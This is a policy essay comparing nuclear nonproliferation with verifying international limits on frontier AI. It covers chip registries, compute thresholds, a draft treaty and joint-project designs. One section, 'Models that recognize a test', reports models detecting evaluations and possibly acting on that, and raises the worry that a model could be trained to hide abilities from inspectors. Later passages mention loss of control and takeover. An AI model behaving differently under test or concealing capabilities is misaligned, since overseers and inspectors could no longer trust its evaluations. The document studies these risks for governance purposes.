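| Production plant | Enrichment plant | Data center |
| Work done | Separative work units | Floating-point operations |
| Product | Enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy |
| Threshold | 20 percent uranium-235, and about 90 percent for weapons | None agreed; proposed limits run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP |
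| Test | Weighing and sampling | Trials of what a model can do and how it behaves |

The comparison works well for the first three rows and badly for the last three.

### Few suppliers and large buildings

Chips are easier to control at the source than uranium, which prospectors kept finding in new places after 1946. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies their production depends on. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data center. But China is developing its own supply chain, which a scheme covering only the established suppliers would miss.

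The chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace most of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

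Large data centers are easy to spot because they need a lot of power and cooling. One program that scans satellite images detected every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only a few. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

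These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that their figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### A draft treaty for AI chips

The fullest plan for inspecting AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. A treaty that permitted a supervised project would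 need many of the same checks.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. A developer planning any run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

The rules for chips are more like nuclear safeguards:

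- **Registration.** Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and report the type, number and location of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
- **Production.** Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory until someone installed them in a declared facility. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
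- **Use.** Inspectors would watch the declared facilities continuously, with cameras and with measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the registration rule by accident. Any larger cluster outside a declared facility would be a violation, whatever it was used for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed policing uranium mines in the same way.

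Scher and colleagues compare the monitoring to that of the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But their draft treaty gives the main rivals much more power than the IAEA does. The United States and China could each veto decisions of its technical body, and inspectors from either country could refuse to approve a training run. In that respect the draft is closer to the rules of URENCO's Joint Committee, where one objection is enough to block a decision.

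AI inspectors would also learn more than nuclear inspectors do. URENCO can hide its rotors from inspectors, but an AI developer would have to show them its training code to prove it was using only approved methods. The draft treaty includes rules against copying, but Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that it would give up the American lead in AI.

They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it.

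### No equivalent of weapons-grade

The thresholds for uranium have a physical basis. Below about 20 percent uranium-235, a bomb would need an impractically large amount of material, and any competent laboratory can measure the percentage. Because nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it, AI has no such threshold, and a limit on compute is a substitute for a limit on capability.

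Researchers disagree about where to set a limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit.

The choice of limit determines which hidden sites a rival has to worry about. The times below assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

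| H100s at the site | How visible it is if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Hardly at all | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to miss | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site with 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, and satellites would probably not detect the site. If the limit were 10²⁷, the same site would take far too long to exceed it, and a cheater would need a cluster large enough to attract attention. The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also allows much more capable models.

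A compute limit that was right when governments signed the treaty would soon be too high, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach it today, but about six weeks after three years of such progress. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

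Nothing like this has happened with uranium enrichment. Better centrifuges have cut the cost of a separative work unit, but a bomb still requires the same number of units.

To keep the limit meaningful, MIRI's draft would also restrict research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a large cluster, and a government that wanted the result would have a strong reason to help hide it.

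### Copying the weights

Nuclear accounting works because uranium cannot be copied. Whatever goes into a plant must come out or still be inside, so a missing kilogram is evidence that something is wrong. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be copied while the original stays in place, so an inspector counting them would find nothing missing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

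A theft of model weights would not show up in a count of chips, just as A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs did not show up in uranium accounts. But Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium. A government that stole model weights would already have the finished product, and could run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Governments can't recall these open-weight models once people have copies. MIRI accepts this in its draft and tries only to prevent large amounts of further training.

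Open-weight models also show how briefly a restriction on access might work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on November 4, 2026, a closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of AI tests 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days. Several earlier releases had trailed by roughly two to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete.

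If a government denied its rivals access to the best closed model, they might have something as good within three or four months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb.

Raschka measured the gap from the day each closed model became public. Developers may have had equally good private models earlier, so the real gap could be longer. The figures also come from a period when no treaty limited developers' compute, and limits on chips and training would slow the followers too. The three-month figure is therefore a warning mainly about plans that restrict access to finished models but leave everyone free to train new ones.

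### Business on the same chips

At an enrichment plant, inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by sampling the gas. Data centers are harder to check, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run models for customers, and neither activity leaves anything to sample.

Training with the algorithms of 2025 required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slower cables, so that a company could still serve its customers but could not train a large model. A method for training across slow connections would undermine this, which is one reason the draft restricts research into such methods.

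The slower cables would also help only if running existing models were safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved considerably since then. If they can now do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than detecting a training run.

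Nuclear reactors pose a milder version of this problem, since inspectors can at least count the spent fuel assemblies that hold the plutonium.

Military data centers would also cause trouble. MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and uses more automated monitoring instead. Euratom went further and exempted French military material. The United States and China would each ask for leniency at the sites the other most wanted to see. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if countries saw it as unfair.

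### Models that recognize a test

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by testing the finished model directly. But an AI model, unlike a uranium sample, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published the report on December 2, 2026. In 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

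A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure whether the model acts on it by examining the model's internal activity during its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the suspicion appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

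A good result on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence than a good uranium sample. It would be weaker still to a rival, who might suspect that the developer had trained the model to hide some of its abilities from inspectors. This is a strong reason to monitor chips as well as models, even though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### What inspectors could use in late 2026

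Supporters of inspection have answers to some of these problems, but the tools are at very different stages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, sorted them by how ready they were. These are some of its examples:

| Purpose | Ready to use | Still in research and development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Cloud providers' records, power measurements, trade data | Meters on the chip that count its operations |
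| Verification | Physical inspection | Technical proof of what a training run did |
| Enforcement | Export controls, limits on cloud access | Off-switches built into the hardware |

The survey concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are not ready. For example, a power meter can show that a data center is busy, but an inspector needs to know how much training it has done.

Scher and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that secure devices on chips would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. The devices would have to withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Installing them in existing chips might then take another year or two, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were.

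Another approach would not rely on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes recording all traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world at the connection they share. Neither side would need to trust processors supplied by the other. The recordings would provide raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether that use was allowed.

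Chip registries need less new technology. A registry that began now would miss many of the chips already in use, but these would gradually matter less because AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas weapons-grade uranium lasts almost indefinitely. However, better algorithms would reduce this advantage by making the remaining unregistered chips more useful each year.

Even a complete registry would give little warning if a government expelled the inspectors and kept its chips. By the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in three hours. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take four months, which might give other governments time to respond. To make a response easier, MIRI's draft would gather chips in known places, where other countries could disable them, and allow a cap on the production of new ones. A country hosting the chips would have to accept in advance that its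 rivals could destroy them, as would the host of a centrifuge plant on an island in the Gulf.

The simplest and most dependable check available in 2026 is for inspectors to stand in a data center and confirm that the power is off, which does not require reading anyone's code. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort if other methods leave doubt. This check would be useful for enforcing a ban, but much less useful for a project that several powers had agreed to allow, because its chips would have to stay on.

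## Could rival powers share or approve a frontier AI project?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several designs for a shared frontier AI project, but none has a convincing way to satisfy a rival as strong as China. Three of the six main designs would leave the United States in control. The other three could include China but include little detail on how to win its agreement.

Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do.

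| Design | Precedent | Who would control it | Who is left outside | Why outsiders might tolerate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan for AI | The 1946 American proposal | A treaty body led by the United States and China | Smaller powers, at first | Nobody would build superintelligence |
| MAGIC | Partly CERN and ITER | The states that sign | Any state that refuses | They could join later and share the benefits |
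| CERN for AI | The European physics laboratory | A growing group of countries and companies | Whoever has not joined | Civilian aims and wide access |
| Intelsat for AGI | A satellite network of the 1960s | The United States, with 52 percent of votes | China, unless it buys a minority share | Free equity, cheap access, promises about sovereignty |
| Allied partnership | The F-35 fighter | The United States | China and Russia | Allies make a surprise attack harder to plan |
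| Open shareholding | Ordinary multinational companies | Shareholders and the host government | Nobody who can buy shares, except from the technology | Profits and some votes |

### Designs that could include China

The activist Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten organizations that lobbies people close to President Trump. It wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and grave misuse of AI without concentrating power further. Guerreschi thinks Trump is the one to persuade, because President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for global AI governance. That seems too hopeful, because a general call for control is weak evidence of which terms a government would accept. Molotov called for international control of atomic energy in 1946 while Soviet engineers were working on a bomb.

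*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws a more cautious lesson. It attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and suggests building trust first, as in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side in SALT checked the other mainly with its own satellites and other remote sensors, so neither had to admit many inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a data center is computing.

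*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive joint laboratory. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would operate from a highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP and deny AI chips to states that refused to sign the agreement. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

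The proposal lets every state join the ban but may limit who can do the most sensitive research. A country could therefore give up its own frontier AI without getting any of its scientists into the laboratory. A small country with no prospect of competing might accept that, but China would be giving up much more. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

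In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage describes a looser "CERN for AI", a civilian project that would start with a few countries and companies and grow. The partners would first build secure chips and data centers, then work together on safety, and only then pool their efforts to make AI much more capable. Brundage worries that a member with a secret project might vote to slow the shared one while its own caught up. One remedy would be to leave some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no competing project to protect.

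Distance from military use best explained which earlier programs rivals accepted, but Brundage has not decided what to do about military uses. In Europe, "CERN for AI" often means something more modest, a publicly funded European laboratory that would compete with the American and Chinese ones and would not need either country's approval.

### Intelsat and the rival that stayed out

Intelsat was an international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents it as proof that several countries can develop a strategically important technology together. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted partners largely to gain influence in developing countries and a victory over the Soviet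 Union in the space race.

Under the interim agreements of 1964, Intelsat weighted votes by how much each member expected to use the system, with international telephone traffic as the guide. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent. It could block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then pass those decisions with their support and without the Europeans.

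The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, the international satellite communications network. Most of its long-distance communication was domestic, so it had little need of the network and would presumably have had few votes in it. The United States had not tried hard to include it. Within a month of passing its satellite law in August 1962, the US government had decided to keep the United Nations out of the talks, partly because it feared Soviet delaying tactics. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

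Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder because the United States probably would not accept it.

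The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would together receive 10 percent for free, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

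China would have very little power under these rules. Half of the free equity is divided equally among countries and half by population. With about 17 percent of the world's people, China would get roughly 0.9 percent of the total. Even if it also bought the entire 23 percent on sale, it could not block either kind of decision without allies. In URENCO, by contrast, any one of the three governments can stop the technology from leaving the partnership.

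China would also receive cheap but restricted access to the models and the right to trade in AI products. The members would promise not to use AI to violate China's sovereignty, though this promise would matter most once they were strong enough to break it.

Intelsat is a poor guide to how a rival would react to this plan. It never asked the Soviet Union to stop building satellites, and the Soviet Union lost little by staying out. A country outside the AGI project would have to stop training frontier models or lose its AI trade with the members. Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not plan to pursue most of this work further. It summarizes the plan as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States ran everything else.

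### Why China might tolerate an American-led project

Belfield calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage. Belfield considers CERN, ITER and the space station misleading models because they have no significant military use, and prefers the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared costs and received different levels of access while the United States kept the leading role. In an AI version, the United States would consult allies and companies but make the final decisions.

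Belfield argues that China would still have less to fear from this project than from a purely American one. A president could not easily prepare a surprise attack with AI if several allied governments and companies had to go along with it. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run would begin and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of that information to China. Sharing edited safety assessments with China might also help reassure it.

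This is plausible, but it depends on the allies objecting. They may instead share Washington's fears, as the Dutch government did in 2026 when it defended using URENCO's technology for British submarine fuel. China would probably want outside checks on an allied AI project, as the Soviet Union did with Euratom. Belfield suggests that the project could become the main place for monitoring and inspection of the kind used in arms control.

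Open shareholding would require fewer new institutions. One or more American AI companies would sell shares worldwide, including to foreign governments, perhaps with a 20 percent limit per country. The United States would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreigners to sell. Some data centers would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke these promises.

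If investors in China could buy shares in American AI companies, they would gain from American success, which might make their government a little less anxious to race. But the United States could still forbid the companies to sell their best models abroad, and foreign shareholders would have no more power to override that ban than Iran had over Eurodif's uranium. Even supporters of open shareholding expect rivals to continue their own AI projects.

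### Speed

ITER's members took 21 years after the 1985 Geneva summit to sign an agreement. Governments may have far less time to agree on a shared AI project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed.

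Intelsat is the best evidence that governments can move faster. The United States passed its satellite law in August 1962 without a serious plan for the international side, and its partners signed the interim agreements two years later. The negotiations moved quickly because few parties took part, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States had technology nobody else could match. The parties also postponed the hardest disputes. The United States got control at the start in return for promising to renegotiate later, and in 1973 the renegotiated terms capped its vote at 40 percent.

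Even an agreement reached within two years of December 2026 would come too late if the AI Futures Project is right. A negotiation between the United States and China would presumably take longer than Intelsat's did, because Intelsat's founders were allies.

Postponing disputes would also be harder with AI. Europeans could accept American control of the first satellites because they expected their own technology to improve before the renegotiation. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI schedules the permanent settlement for up to five years after AGI arrives, or for 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, the country that controlled the interim project might be too strong for anyone to bargain with.

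Forethought has also sketched an emergency procedure in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would cover only the start of the talks, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. A longer pause would help more, but a rival would first have to trust that the pause was real.

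Approving a project should take less time than building one together. Two governments could agree on a few conditions, such as advance notice of large training runs, without creating a company, choosing a site or dividing contracts. They would still have to agree on who checks that the conditions are met. In 1946 American officials drafted two detailed plans for atomic control in under six months, but the disagreement about inspection and who should go first remained.

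### Companies already own the technology

In 1946 the United States government owned the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, so it could offer them to an international authority without buying out shareholders. Private companies own most frontier AI and already earn large revenues from it. A government that wanted to hand this AI to a joint project would have to pay the companies, force them, or make joining attractive.

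Belfield thinks nationalization very unlikely. Buying the leading American companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and strong political opposition. Many of the companies' employees and executives hold much of their wealth in company shares. When Belfield wrote in 2024, technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a president who took away their future AI profits might cause a stock market crash.

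Intelsat avoided this problem because the US government acted before satellite communications had become a large business. The telephone company AT&T already planned its own network, but Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to manage the American side. Half of COMSAT's shares went to telecommunications companies and half to the public. An AI project doing the same in 2026 would have to displace companies that already had customers around the world.

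International control is compatible with private ownership, since URENCO is a commercial company supervised by three governments. Most of the AI designs would also keep private developers. Under Forethought's proposal, one or more of them would be paid to train models for the project, with runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. Under Belfield's, the project would get the newest chips first, and they would later be sold to other developers. Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid harsher regulation, but leaves open how they would make money from what the project develops.

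The larger training runs Forethought proposes would attract companies to the project but alarm China. They would also speed up AI, which Forethought accepts because a project with a big lead could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. China would have to trust the project to slow down at those moments.

A project that included China would also need Chinese companies to change their business practices. Several of them publish their models' weights, and a joint project would struggle to keep its methods secret if its members gave away models built with those methods.

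### Leaving with the model

A country that seizes an enrichment plant still needs time to make bomb material and build weapons, and its rivals may already have bombs. A member that left an AI project, however, could take a finished model, because weights are easy to copy. If the model could do AI research, the member might use it to build better ones and gain a decisive lead before the others responded. Forethought lists this as an open problem and asks whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such an advantage.

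The safeguards proposed so far would make a seizure harder. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds agreed. It would also spread the data centers over several countries and give the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut the centers down. Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the training methods so that one leaker could reveal only part of them, but warns that this much secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

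Encryption protects a model better in storage than in use, because chips normally need to read the unencrypted weights to run the model. Some chips have protected areas that could keep the weights hidden, but Brundage notes that a full-size model does not fit in them. People are even harder to control than weights. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar scientists who leave MAGIC from doing similar work elsewhere, but such a ban would be hard to enforce on someone who fled abroad, as A. Q. Khan did.

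The threat is smaller if every member has its own copy of the model. A member that left would not deprive the others of anything, and it could gain an advantage only by having more chips or by ignoring safety rules that the others still followed. It might lose access to new chips, which would eventually hurt it, though perhaps not soon enough.

### A US-China project with two data centers

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to spread nuclear plants among the powers so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be equally equipped. Suppose the United States and China tried this with AI by building a data center with 500,000 H100 chips in each country and agreeing to a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At full efficiency, the run would take about 12 days using both centers and about 23 days using only one.

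If both centers hold a complete copy of the model, seizing one gives the host nothing that the other side lacks, so the 1946 idea works to that extent. But the consultants expected the Authority to own all the dangerous plants, whereas both countries would have many chips outside this project. If each center had half a million chips, and American companies had four million more and Chinese companies one million, a breakup would leave the United States with 4.5 million and China with 1.5 million. To equalize the totals, the partners would have to put three million more of the project's chips in China than in the United States, which American export controls are meant to prevent. These numbers are invented, but any large gap in chips outside the project would upset the balance between the two centers.

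The partners could instead divide the model so that neither center ever held all of it, which would keep either government from leaving with a working copy. Training would be slower, because the two halves would have to exchange data across an ocean throughout the run. Belfield cites an experiment in which spreading the training of a small model over several places made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. At that rate, the 12-day run would take 20 to 27 days. Each country could train the model about as fast at its own center, so the partners would gain almost no speed by working together. The slowdown might be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

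The warning time would also be much shorter than the year or more that the consultants expected after a seizure. A host with a complete model could use it immediately and repeat the whole training run in just over three weeks. Shutdown switches would help the other government respond if the host had not disconnected them first. They would also let either government stop the project, or threaten to stop it, during an unrelated dispute.

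The two governments would still have to decide who goes first. If American developers shared their methods before China admitted inspectors, they would lose part of their lead. If China opened its data centers first, it would reveal its facilities and might get nothing in return. The United States and China are closer to equal than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, because the best public Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Zaidi and Dafoe thought rough equality might have allowed simultaneous concessions in 1946.

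A working agreement between the two strongest AI powers would frighten other countries, including Russia, India and the European states, because they would be excluded from the joint project. Russia could threaten the data centers with nuclear weapons, and balancing the two centers would not reassure Russia.

### Losing control of a shared system

Shared ownership is meant to stop one country from using AI against another, but it does not prevent developers from losing control of a system that pursues aims they never intended. The nuclear cases offer little guidance on loss of control, because uranium has no aims and does not move on its own.

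A joint project could handle an AI accident badly. Forethought warns that bureaucracy might lead to incompetence and then to an AI takeover. In 2026 NASA and Russia disagreed about how to repair the space station's leaks. A dispute between two governments over whether an AI model was behaving dangerously could be just as hard to settle, and they might have less time to settle it.

Approval by rivals could also remove a check on the project. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a rival might disable a project that seemed to be getting out of control. A government that had approved the project would have promised not to interfere with it, so the government would need a right to withdraw approval and some safe way to have the system stopped.

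Supporters of a joint project expect it to reduce accidents overall. Brundage points out that the best safety and security engineers are spread across competing companies, so each now helps only one. In a shared project, they could test one another's models. A project far ahead of its competitors could also take its time. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC begin with models no more capable than existing ones and expand only after proving them safe.

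These benefits depend heavily on who joins. If China stays outside and keeps up, the project will still be under pressure to hurry. The risk of accidents is therefore an argument for including China, even though the risk of theft is Belfield's main argument for excluding it.

Fear of accidents may also give the US and Chinese governments a common interest that the US and the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's effects, and a Soviet bomb was mainly a danger to other countries. An AI system out of control could also harm the country that built it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that an agreement not to risk losing control should not be hard and would fit on one page, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported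 that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda that month.

A shared fear of losing control of AI is probably the best reason to expect more cooperation on AI than on the bomb. Yet it supports joint limits and shared safety research better than it supports a joint laboratory, because governments that fear losing control can both choose to wait. It also applies only while both governments believe in the danger. A leader who thinks accidents are unlikely will see a limit mostly as a way of losing the race. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described the US and China as each seeing the other as the problem.

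### What governments had proposed by December 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promised a channel for communicating about incidents. The two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

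On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but said they would keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

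Exchanging test methods is useful and requires little of either country, but it does not let Chinese inspectors into an American data center or give either country a say in what the other trains.

American domestic policy did not go much further toward shared control. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law with outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. These rules might make American AI safer for everyone, but China would have no vote on them and Congress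 could repeal them.

China's proposals have also stopped short of a joint frontier project. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. In October, China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) quoted experts who wanted the United States to be more open and work with developing countries, including China, on AI security. China, which is trying to catch up, would gain from that openness, much as the Soviet Union would have gained from Gromyko's 1946 proposal to exchange scientific information before any agreement on inspection.
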